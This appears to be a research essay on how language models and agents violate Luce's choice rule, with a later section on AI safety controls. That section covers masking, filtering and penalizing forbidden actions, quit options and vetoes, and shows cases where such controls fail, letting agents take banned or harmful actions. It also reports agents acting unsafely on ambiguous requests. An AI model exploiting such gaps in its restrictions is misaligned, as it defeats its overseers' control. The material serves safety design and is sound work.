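| Typical shift, related padding | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The shift grew with each doubling of the list, without levelling off. A shift of 1 would turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. Unrelated padding also moved the odds against the correct label on average, and accuracy fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. With 255 options, the padding received only 6.8% of the probability.

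The length of the request might have caused this. To check, the researchers kept the two options fixed and added up to 128 unrelated questions to the same request. The average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.0006, so the effect comes from the list of options, not the length of the request.

A program can remove the effect by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, instead of asking it to choose from a list, and then taking the label with the highest probability of "yes". The ratios between those probabilities changed by no more than about 0.02, whatever else was on the list. This method is argmax with nearly fixed scores, so by Arrow and Sen's theorem its choice should stay the same when other options are removed.

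Asking separate questions was 8.7 points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list. The gap was larger with 128 options, where separate questions scored 69.3% and choosing from the list scored 84.9%. Ties explain little of this, because separate questions would still lag by about seven points even if every tie counted as correct. The list probably helps by showing Jev which distinction matters. "Card delivery estimate" may be a reasonable description of a message about a missing card until "card arrival" appears beside it. Rajput and colleagues recommend choosing from the list when a user needs a decision, and asking separate questions when a user needs scores that stay comparable across lists.

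The test covered one version of one model on one kind of task. Humans did little to check its materials; an AI model drafted the paraphrases and reviewed a sample of the similar labels.

### Portfolio choices and position bias

In the portfolio task that Buchanan and Foster gave to twelve language models, each model named its choice by a letter. Every portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The researchers first offered two portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. If the added portfolio changed the odds between the first two by a factor of f, counting changes in either direction as 1 or more, the model's score for that comparison was

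2 / (1 + f)

A model that followed Luce's rule would score 1, and one whose odds tripled would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. If every shift in a model's odds were the same size, those averages would correspond to changes by factors of about 1.2 and 15.

Buchanan and Foster call independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest axiom across all the models. The models did much better on other tests of consistency, and their rankings rarely formed cycles, for example. But eleven of the twelve scored even lower on a test that listed the same portfolio twice, as A and as B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 because each picked one letter almost every time.

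This position bias could explain the independence result, since adding a third portfolio also changes the layout of the list. Buchanan and Foster suggest such a link and report that the two scores are strongly correlated, but the correlation in their published figures is only about 0.24 across the twelve models. For example, Ministral 3 had a severe position bias but scored 0.824 for independence, while Gemma 2 had little bias and scored 0.327.

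The researchers also swapped the portfolios' positions and averaged the resulting log-odds. This cancels a constant position bias, but not one that varies with the options. Position bias could therefore explain part of the result, though probably not all of it. The scores may also overstate the practical damage, because the models' rankings stayed fairly stable while the strength of their preferences changed. Only choices between nearly equal portfolios were likely to flip.

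### Separating set effects from order effects

A *set effect* is a change in choice caused by which options are on the menu, and an *order effect* is a change caused by where they appear. Experiments that add an option can confound the two. If a new option goes at the top of a list, the option that was first becomes second, and a model that tends to pick whatever is listed first may stop picking the old option for that reason alone.

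Viewing order can strongly affect choices even when the menu stays the same. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents built on 17 language models open two product pages and put one product in the basket. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to. People showed a difference of 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers matched the products' ratings, or both ratings and prices, most models responded to order, usually favouring the second product.

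The standard remedy for order effects is to run every order and average the results, but the average can be misleading. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that an agent that always takes the first of two products ends up with a 50% share for each, the same as an indifferent agent. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, taking the first product in about 97% of trials.

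Averaging across orders also hides how position interacts with other features of a product. Buecheler and colleagues added the sentence "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matching products, then raised that product's price until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point was 6.1% when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. With the orders pooled, it was 1.6%, which is below the average of the two. The pooled figure describes how GPT-4o chooses when it sees both orders equally often, not how it would choose without its position bias.

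Jev was also tested in this study and chose the first product in 60.1% of trials, although it had shown almost no bias towards the first label in the labelling test. The difference is probably due to how similar the options were. A message usually fits one label much better than the other, whereas the products differed only in price and a sentence or so of text. Buecheler and colleagues describe Jev as picking the first product when nothing else separates the two. Even in the labelling test, position shifted the log-odds by 0.26 on contested news articles, but towards the second label.

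A model that always picks by position can pass a test of Luce's rule if the researcher averages over all orders. It picks each of two options half the time and each of three a third of the time, so the odds between any two stay even. A model that picks by position only some of the time can fail the test even after this averaging. An example is a model that prefers one answer to another by 3 to 1 and follows Luce's rule nine times in ten, but otherwise picks a position at random.

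| | First answer | Second answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers alone | 72.5% | 27.5% | 2.6 to 1 |
| With a much stronger third answer | 10.1% | 5.6% | 1.8 to 1 |

The third answer takes 90% of the picks that the model makes by Luce's rule, so random picks make up a larger share of what the other two receive, and the odds between them move towards even. The data therefore violate Luce's rule, even though the researcher has balanced the orders perfectly and the model's judgement of the answers hasn't changed.

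*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) addresses this problem in a test of language models as judges. The experiment adds an answer closely related to one already on the menu and uses a matched placebo to remove most of the distortion from position. The added answer still tended to take votes from the related one. In a statistical model of the votes, seven of eight combinations of judge and relationship pointed towards a similarity effect, five of them clearly. The set of options can therefore affect judges' choices even after a careful correction for order.

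A model's choice can still depend on which other options are on the menu even when it doesn't depend on their order. *Prism-1* (2026) discusses methods that sort the options before the model reads them, or that give all the options the same position inside the model. Both remove the effect of the order in which a user lists the options, but neither guarantees Luce's rule, because the model can still read every option before it scores any of them. Conversely, the choice of a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option on a list depends heavily on order, but never changes when options it didn't take are deleted.

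In the Jev test, adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the log-odds by 0.10 when the new label came last and by 0.18 when it came first. Rajput and colleagues put the new label last for their main results, so a user who lists options in an arbitrary order may see larger shifts than they reported.

### Choosing from hundreds of candidates

An agent that selects a tool, a document or a diagnosis may face hundreds of options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the one right candidate from among up to 639 wrong ones. In a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with five candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Accuracy declined faster in smaller models. On questions that required finding the right passage of text, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with five candidates to 28.7% with 160.

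A decline in accuracy isn't enough to show menu dependence. Even a model with a fixed score for every candidate would make more mistakes on a longer list, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong one to score above the right one. The researchers found stronger evidence by splitting the candidates into small groups, having the model pick a winner from each, and repeating this with the winners until one was left. An argmax rule with fixed scores and no ties would pick the same winner this way as from the full list. Yet with 160 candidates, splitting raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by roughly 20 points on both tasks.

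The order of the candidates seems to explain more of the decline than prompt length does. In the medical task with 160 candidates, the three models that the researchers examined made between 46% and 81% of their picks from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. When the researchers kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved the right one further down, Llama 3.1 8B became less likely to find it. By contrast, adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt changed accuracy by between +7 and −9 points, with no consistent pattern across models and tasks.

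Averaging over several shuffled orders helped about as much as splitting the list into groups, and splitting also moves each candidate closer to the top of its list. Lin and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a long list changes how models compare candidates, but weaker evidence that the set of candidates has an effect separate from their order.

### Why some studies find attraction and Jev shows similarity

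Earlier experiments on language models mostly looked for the attraction effect. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models chose among products with a price and a quality rating, with and without a decoy. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or strengthens human-like biases, but their results for decoys are mixed.

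| Change in the share of the option the decoy should help | When that option is the dearer one | When it is the cheaper one |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | +2 points | −15 points |
| Flan-T5, its tuned version | −18 points | +20 points |
| Mistral | +3 points | −5 points |
| Mistral-Instruct, its tuned version | +24 points | −3 points |

An attraction effect should produce gains in both columns. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive option less often and the cheaper one more often, which looks more like a general shift towards low prices whenever a third product is added. Mistral-Instruct showed a strong effect only when the decoy favoured the more expensive product.

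In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs in which two qualifications mattered equally. For a nursing post, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had the reverse. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years and five, so the first candidate beat it on both qualifications but the second beat it on only one. Averaged over all orders of the candidates, adding the decoy raised the share of choices going to the candidate who beat it on both qualifications in every job for GPT-3.5 and in five of the six for GPT-4. A warning in the prompt about decoys didn't remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, fake application slightly worse than the real one.

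They then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. A decoy that was worse than only one of the two candidates generally helped that candidate, while a decoy that was worse than both had little influence. In the portfolio experiment, the added option was also worse than both others but still shifted the odds. These results are compatible because Valkanova and Yordanov measured whether one candidate gained on average, while Buchanan and Foster's score counts shifts in both directions. If a decoy helped one portfolio on some menus and the other on the rest, the score would be low even if the average shift were zero.

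Jev's results differ because the added options were of another kind. In the hiring test, the numbers show that the decoy is a worse version of one candidate. A label such as "card delivery estimate" is only similar in meaning to another label, not a better or worse version of it. A message that makes one label plausible therefore tends to make the other plausible too, and the two split the same probability. This is close to the set-up in which people show the similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues rejected the attraction effect for labels of this kind and left clearly inferior decoys to future work, so their test doesn't show that Jev is immune to such decoys.

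The same language models can show both attraction and *repulsion*, in which a decoy makes choosers less likely to pick the option it resembles. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found both in several GPT models, along with similarity and compromise effects. People don't always show attraction either. Rath and colleagues found it only when the decoy was clearly worse than one option but not the other.

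Even the evidence for a similarity effect in Jev is incomplete. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer hurt the wrong answer, so adding one similar to the correct answer should have hurt the correct answer, but it made no detectable difference. A small loss may have been hidden because even unrelated labels moved the odds towards the correct answer, by about 0.04. Compared with unrelated labels, a label similar to the wrong answer helped the correct answer by about 0.06, and one similar to the correct answer hurt it by about 0.03, though the 0.03 is within the range of error. When the added label came first on the list, one similar to the correct answer moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.10, which a similarity effect can't explain.

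### Many rules fit the same shifts

If adding an option changes the odds between two others, the chooser isn't following Luce's rule across those two menus, but many other rules could explain its choices.

Details of the data can sometimes rule out a particular choice rule. Suppose Jev divided its scores by the gap between the highest and lowest on the list before applying softmax. An unrelated label with a very low score would widen the gap, so adding it would always bring the odds between the original two labels closer to even. Adding many unrelated labels did push the odds against the correct answer, as this rule would predict. But adding just one tended to strengthen Jev's preference for the label it already favoured when that label was correct, so the rule can't account for both results.

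The attraction effect has several competing explanations even in people. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the effect from a rule that ranks the options on each attribute and adds up the ranks. A simple version works like the Borda count, with attributes in place of voters. For example, price might count for 55% and quality for 45%, with customers choosing televisions in proportion to the points each television earns.

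| Television | Points without the decoy | Share | Points with the decoy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, quality 60 | 0.55 | 55% | 1.10 | 37% |
| $500, quality 80 | 0.45 | 45% | 1.45 | 48% |
| $550, quality 75 (decoy) | – | – | 0.45 | 15% |

The decoy ranks between the other two televisions on quality and last on price, so it widens the $500 television's lead on quality but not the $300 television's lead on price. The $500 television then overtakes the $300 one and its share rises, which breaks regularity even though the importance of price and quality hasn't changed.

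*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains the same effect by a different mechanism. In its model, options bring related options to mind, so a customer who looks at the decoy is more likely to think of the $500 television and buy it. A researcher couldn't determine which account was right from sales figures for these three products alone.

Human-like behaviour also doesn't mean that a model works as people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, kept the menu fixed and changed the description of the shopping trip, for example from replacing a worn-out product to considering an upgrade. All twelve models, like people, chose the premium product more often when the description suggested pleasure than when it suggested a practical errand. One theory of human choice explains this as a shift of attention from price to quality. The researchers could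 test this explanation for ten of the models, by slightly varying price and quality and measuring how much each affected the choice. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed the predicted change for both price and quality, and 12% showed the reverse for both.

Experiments can better distinguish the candidate rules by adding options for which the rules predict different choices. One such option is a *phantom decoy*, which the chooser can see but can't pick. Suppose the shop displays a $450 television with a quality score of 85 and marks it as sold out. Under the associative account, it brings the similar $500 television to mind and raises that television's sales. Under the simple ranking rule, if customers rank the phantom along with the rest, the $500 television gets 0.45 points against 1.10 for the $300 one, so its share of sales should fall. Several experiments with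 people found that phantoms make the similar option more popular. Valkanova and Yordanov saw the same tendency in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though less consistently than with ordinary decoys. This tendency is some evidence against the simple ranking rule for those models.

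## Restricting an AI's actions as a safety measure

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to make AI agents less dangerous. One is to narrow the range of actions an agent can take. Another is to have a separate, more trustworthy AI estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and block those that are too risky. A non-maximizing agent's response to such restrictions depends partly on how the designer enforces them.

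### Three ways to forbid an action

A designer can mask a forbidden action before the agent chooses, or filter it out afterwards. A third method is to leave the action available, give it a very low score and rely on the choice rule to reject it. This penalty is easy to program, and it is the usual way to implement masking for softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes how programmers replace a forbidden action's score with a number such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability practically zero.

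Nardo uses the same idea to define *constrained optimization* for rules in general. In Nardo's notation, a rule takes the scores of a fixed set of options and returns the acceptable ones, so there is no smaller menu to give it. Nardo instead keeps the illegal options in the set and assigns them a payoff, written ⊥, that the rule never accepts unless it has to:

if the rule accepts an option with payoff ⊥, then every option has payoff ⊥

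Giving an action a payoff of minus infinity has the same effect on argmax as masking it, because argmax never chooses that action if another is available.

Under the professor's better-than-average rule, masking an option can give a different result from penalizing it. Suppose the university forbids the professor to admit Charlie. Masking Charlie, which removes him from the applicants, lets in Alice, who scored 5, but not Bob, who scored 4. Scoring Charlie at −100 instead lowers the mean to about −30, so Bob gets in too, as would an applicant who scored −20. An infinite penalty lowers the mean to minus infinity, so everyone scores at least the mean and gets in, including Charlie.

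If scores can be any number, no payoff meets Nardo's condition for this rule. For example, a student with −100 is above average if everyone else has −200. If genuine scores are never negative, −100 does meet the condition, since Charlie could pass only if everybody had −100. But Bob still gets in, so a rule can reliably reject the penalized option while the size of the penalty still affects how it treats the others.

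Nardo leaves open how to define constrained optimization for a rule with no such payoff. The obvious answer is to mask the forbidden actions before applying the rule, which requires the rule to be defined for every menu. A designer can meet this requirement if their code can compute an average over any list.

### Six rules under the three methods

Suppose the database agent can rebuild the database (90), add an index (70), restart the server (40) or purge old records (20), and an administrator forbids the rebuild. The table compares six versions of the agent. The fixed-threshold version accepts anything scoring at least 60 and has no fallback. The slack is 30 and the softmax temperature is 25. The quantilizer has q = 0.5 and a uniform base distribution over the four actions. For the two random rules, filtering means redrawing until the pick is permitted.

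| Rule | No ban | Rebuild masked | Rebuild filtered | Rebuild scored −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | Rebuild | Index | Nothing | Index |
| Fixed threshold | Rebuild, index | Index | Index | Index |
| Slack | Rebuild, index | Index, restart | Index | Index, restart |
| Better than average | Rebuild, index | Index | Index | Index, restart, purge |
| Quantilizer | Rebuild 50%, index 50% | Index 67%, restart 33% | Index 100% | Index 50%, restart 50% |
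| Softmax | Rebuild 61%, index 27%, restart 8%, purge 4% | Index 70%, restart 21%, purge 9% | Index 70%, restart 21%, purge 9% | As masked, but rebuild 0.08% |

Only the fixed threshold gives the same result under all three methods. The better-than-average rule does worst under the penalty, which lowers the mean from 55 to 7.5 and makes even the purge acceptable.

The quantilizer's response depends on how the action is restricted. Masking spreads the rebuild's share of the base distribution over the other three actions. A penalty moves the rebuild to the bottom of the ranking but leaves its quarter of the base distribution there, so the index and the restart fill the top half. A penalty can fail when forbidden actions make up much of the base distribution. If they account for 60% of it, permitted actions fill only 40 of the 50 percentage points in the top half, and forbidden actions fill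 the other 10. The quantilizer will then take a forbidden action one time in five, however large the penalty.

A softmax agent still has a 0.08% chance of rebuilding at each decision, despite the penalty. Over a thousand independent decisions, it would be more likely than not to rebuild at least once. For this agent, a larger penalty does solve the problem.

Filtering never allows an action that the agent would have rejected from the full menu, but it can leave the agent with no action to take. If the administrator also forbids the index, filtering leaves no action under the first four rules, and the quantilizer redraws forever. Softmax still reaches the restart or the purge after about eight draws on average. Under masking, every rule except the fixed threshold still selects an action.

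A satisficer's fallback rule can also lead it to accept penalized actions. Suppose the fixed-threshold agent accepts every option when none reaches 60. If the designer scores the forbidden rebuild and index actions at −100, no option reaches 60, so the agent accepts all four, including the forbidden two. The designer could have avoided this by masking those two actions.

### Banning a token

The order of operations also matters when a developer bans a token from a language model's output. Developers often have a model sample only from its most likely tokens. In *nucleus sampling*, the model draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.8. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the developer bans the first.

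| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 62.5% | 37.5% | – | – |
| Mask, then truncate | – | 66.7% | 33.3% | – |
| Truncate, then remove | – | 100% | – | – |

If the first token is banned and masked before truncation, the remaining tokens have rescaled probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second token's 0.6 is below the 0.8 threshold, so the third token is kept too. If truncation happens first, it keeps only the first two tokens, and the ban then removes the first, leaving only the second. This closely resembles the quantilizer's behaviour, with the model's probabilities used as both the base distribution and the score.

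*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes token restrictions as compatible with any way of picking from the distribution, including *top-k sampling*, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. They are compatible, but with k = 2 the result depends on whether the restriction or the top-k step comes first, in the same way as above.

Neither truncating first nor masking first is always better. Truncating first keeps out unlikely tokens, which are often mistakes, as truncation is meant to do. But if the developer bans the top two tokens, truncating first leaves nothing to sample, while masking first would leave the third and fourth tokens, which together had a 20% chance originally.

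### Masking one step at a time

Plain softmax sampling obeys Luce's rule, so masking a token doesn't change the odds between the others at that step, but it can change the odds between whole outputs. Developers who need valid code or data from a language model often use *grammar-constrained decoding*, which masks every token that cannot lead to a valid output. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that this can make some valid outputs far too likely.

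*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a grammar for strings of five binary digits. Any string that starts with 1 is valid, but the only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000. If a model chooses each digit by a fair coin toss, all 17 valid strings are equally likely, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, which blocks any digit that can't lead to a valid string, the model still starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros. The string 00000 therefore gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the others gets 1/32.

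Park and colleagues saw this in a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. With masking for this grammar, it did so only 30% of the time, because the masking so often forced it to output 00000.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a precise statement of what a restriction should preserve. For any two valid outputs s and s′:

P(s given that the output is valid) / P(s′ given that the output is valid) = P(s) / P(s′)

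Redrawing whole outputs until one is valid follows Luce's rule exactly, because the valid outputs keep their relative probabilities. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this rejection sampling and explains that developers turned to masking, which blocks invalid tokens as the model writes, because redrawing is inefficient. If only one output in a million is valid, the model has to write about a million to get one.

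In principle, a developer can get the right odds without redrawing by giving each permitted token the weight

P(token) × (the chance that the model, left unrestricted, would go on to finish a valid output)

In the coin-toss example, an initial 0 has a weight of 1/2 × 1/16, because all four remaining digits would have to be zeros, and an initial 1 has a weight of 1/2 × 1. The odds of an initial 0 are therefore 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17. Masking in effect treats the second factor as 1 whenever it isn't zero.

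That factor is hard to compute for a real model because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm estimates it from the outputs drawn so far, and the estimates improve with more draws. They compared their method with masking on 36 tasks, drawing 2,000 samples per task from Mistral 7B. On one string-processing task, their method produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, their method produced 69 and masking produced 363, because their method was converging slowly and masking happened to favour the likeliest output. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems overall, so masking distorts the odds but doesn't always make the results worse.

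Özgü and colleagues found a correction that needs less computation. They trained a small model on 1,000 unrestricted outputs per grammar to predict whether an output will turn out valid. They measured distortion with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Over 14 grammars, the average divergence was 0.165 with masking and 0.038 with the corrected version, and the correction didn't slow generation down. It reduced distortion on three of four database queries and increased it on the fourth.

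Those figures may understate the problem. Özgü and colleagues counted only valid outputs that the unrestricted model had produced in 1,000 tries. This would leave out strings that masking favours but the unrestricted model almost never writes, and masking changes the odds of those strings the most.

According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), widely used tools such as XGrammar and Outlines mask one token at a time, so their outputs can satisfy the grammar and still be systematically biased. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between redrawing, which takes a lot of computation, and masking, which can force a model into very unlikely tokens. Developers can also train the model to suit the restriction. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this improved results by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three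 model sizes when the model always chose its most likely permitted token.

An agent's plan is also a sequence, so the same thing can happen when a designer masks its actions one step at a time. Suppose the database agent first chooses, with equal probability, whether to take the database offline. If it leaves the database online, it adds the index. If it takes the database offline, it rebuilds 98% of the time and purges old records 2% of the time, so it purges in 1% of cases overall.

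Now an administrator forbids the rebuild. If the agent redraws whole plans until it gets a permitted one, the chance of a purge rises to about 2%. If the administrator instead masks the rebuild only when the agent reaches that step, the agent still takes the database offline half the time, and purging is then its only remaining option. The chance of a purge rises to 50%, even though the agent chooses by softmax and every step obeys Luce's rule.

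### Masks and penalties in training

Designers can also discourage an action by reducing the agent's reward whenever it tries that action during training. Huang and Ontañón compared such penalties with masking in a simple strategy game where the agent earns reward by harvesting resources. To give a command, the agent picks a square on the map, and usually only two squares hold something it can command. A random guess is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map but only 0.35% on the largest. The table gives the average reward per game, over four training runs of 500,000 steps each.

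| Map | Masked | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 1 | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

Small penalties worked only on the smallest map. With a penalty of 1, agents on the three smaller maps learned to make no invalid moves, but they earned almost no reward. Huang and Ontañón think the penalty discouraged the agents from exploring.

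When the mask was removed after training, the agents named an invalid square about 64 times per game on the smallest map and 165 times on the 16 × 16 map, in games of at most 200 steps (last column). Masking removes the forbidden actions from the training update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them in the situations where they're masked. Even without the mask, the agents did far better than most agents trained with penalties. Their invalid moves only wasted time, but an agent whose forbidden actions are dangerous would need to keep its mask.

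Training also has to take the mask into account. Huang and Ontañón tried a version that sampled from the permitted actions but updated the network as if nothing had been masked. On most maps it earned at least as much reward as proper masking, but its behaviour changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% for proper masking.

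### Replacing a forbidden pick

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare masking with two methods applied after the agent has chosen. *Action replacement* swaps a forbidden pick for a permitted action, which can be random or a fixed failsafe. *Action projection* swaps it for the most similar permitted action, which requires some measure of the distance between actions. Both amount to filtering plus a rule for what to do when the agent's pick is forbidden.

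The choice of substitute can matter more than the choice between masking and filtering. Here is the softmax version of the database agent again, with the rebuild forbidden:

| | Index | Restart | Purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, or redraw | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Replace with a random permitted action | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Always replace with the restart | 27% | 69% | 4% |

Before the rebuild was banned, the agent purged records 4% of the time. Masking more than doubles the chance of a purge. Random replacement raises it sixfold because it divides the rebuild's 61% share equally among the other three actions, whatever their scores. A fixed failsafe is the only one of these methods that keeps the chance at 4%. It breaks Luce's rule, but in a way the designer chose.

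Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone, with five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. This is compatible with Huang and Ontañón's poor results for penalties, because in their game only the penalty steered the agent away from invalid moves. In the pendulum and drone tests, a hard block already prevented forbidden actions, and the penalty only discouraged the agent from proposing them.

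Projection can replace many different forbidden actions with the same permitted action, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem *action aliasing* and describes experiments comparing ways of dealing with it, including penalties.

### Giving agents a way to quit

Designers can sometimes make an agent safer by adding an option. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave language model agents an explicit option to quit a task. They tested 12 models on 144 scenarios with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and an agent that guesses which Alice Smith the user means may let in a stranger.

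Each model worked under three prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third also required it to quit in some cases, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

| | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, quitting offered | Safety, told when to quit | Tasks quit under the third prompt |
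|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Averaged over all 12 models, offering the option raised safety by 0.17, and adding the instructions raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average under the third prompt, though GPT-4o's fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that merely having an exit available doesn't overcome.

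The second prompt may not have added an option to the menu. Quitting meant giving a final answer with an explanation, and agents under the standard prompt could already end a task with a final answer. The second prompt may have worked by drawing attention to this existing option. The larger gain came from telling the agents when to quit, which changes the choice rule more than the menu. The study is good evidence that agents need a usable exit, but it can't separate the effect of having one from the effect of being told about it.

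Adding an exit to a scored menu can also change which other options the agent accepts. Suppose the database agent uses its better-than-average test and can only rebuild (90) or add an index (70). If the designer adds "stop" with a score of 0, the agent will never stop, because 0 is below the average. But the new option lowers the average from 80 to 53, so the index now passes. That is a good outcome here, but on another menu the lower average could let in a worse option. A designer can avoid this by leaving the exit out of the scoring and using a separate check to trigger it.

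### What a hard limit guarantees

One could object that this misses the point of a ban. An administrator who blocks the purge wants the old records to survive, and a reliable mask or filter stops the agent from purging them, whatever its choice rule. The ban works even if nobody understands how the agent chooses, which is a great advantage with a neural network.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. In a small simulated world, an agent can bring people water or work on a task of its own. Each action has a rating between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is to the people it affects. If any action rates at least 1/2, a veto blocks every action rated below 1/2. If none does, the veto blocks all but the highest-rated actions. The agent then takes the permitted action it values most.

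Balogh shows that this veto keeps the agent within the permitted set however much it values actions outside it. Subtracting a fixed penalty has the same effect only if the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 100 stops an argmax agent from taking an action worth 50 more than the best permitted one, but not an action worth 150 more. The veto is also menu-independent as long as the ratings and values stay fixed. It is an argmax rule that ranks actions first by their rating, capped at 1/2, and then by the agent's own values, so it meets Arrow's choice condition.

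The objection is right about the forbidden action, but the ban doesn't guarantee anything about what the agent does instead. If the agent would never have purged the records, blocking the purge prevents no harm, and any change in its other choices is a side effect. This happened when the averaging agent rebuilt the database after an administrator blocked the purge.

In practice, nobody can be sure that an agent would never take a given action, so a ban is also insurance. Suppose that on each decision there is one chance in a thousand that the agent makes a purge that would cost the company $1 million. Blocking the purge saves $1,000 per decision on average, so the ban is worthwhile unless it makes the agent's other choices worse by more than that. Banning a catastrophic action is worthwhile despite almost any side effect on routine choices. But banning a long list of mildly undesirable actions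 that the agent rarely takes could easily do more harm through side effects than it prevents.

### Checks for designers

Before masking actions, a designer should find out how the choice rule sets its standard. A fixed threshold needs no adjustment. With a slack rule or a better-than-average rule, the designer can compute the passing mark from the full menu and keep it after the ban. In the forbidden-rebuild example, the slack rule's mark would then stay at 60 and the restart would remain unacceptable. For a quantilizer, the designer can reset q as described earlier, but only if all the forbidden actions rank below the cutoff.

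Testers should retest an agent after any change to its list of actions, even the removal of an action it never used. A simple test is to run the agent in the same situations with the forbidden actions masked and with them filtered, and compare the results. If the agent chooses randomly, the tester needs enough runs to tell a real difference from noise. If the agent carries out plans with several steps, the tester should compare whole plans, because the agent that purged records half the time would have passed a test of each step separately.

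In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) similarly advise designers to recalibrate a safety cutoff whenever an agent's tools, memory policies or tasks change. The cutoff is part of a system that decides whether the agent's information is good enough to act on. An agent might remember, for example, that a folder holds only temporary files, when a colleague has since started using it for shared results. SafeCommit scores each plausible state of the world by how badly it fits the evidence, discards the states that fit worse than the cutoff, and lets the agent act only if the action would be safe in every remaining state. The paper also recommends removing hard policy violations before calibration, because in a weighted score a good fit on other points could offset them.

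The agent also needs a safe action to fall back on at every step. Krasowski and colleagues build this into their definition of safety by approving an action only if every state it might lead to also has at least one approved action. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore always has an approved action available.

Balogh's simulated world shows why the check has to look ahead. Suppose someone needs water within two steps and the only water is poisoned. If the agent works on its own task for one step, it does no immediate harm, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it, so the person will go thirsty or drink poison. Balogh's ratings include this later harm, so the delay gets only 0.2, the veto blocks it, and the agent replaces the water. When Balogh removed the lookahead, agents missed deadlines that they could have met.

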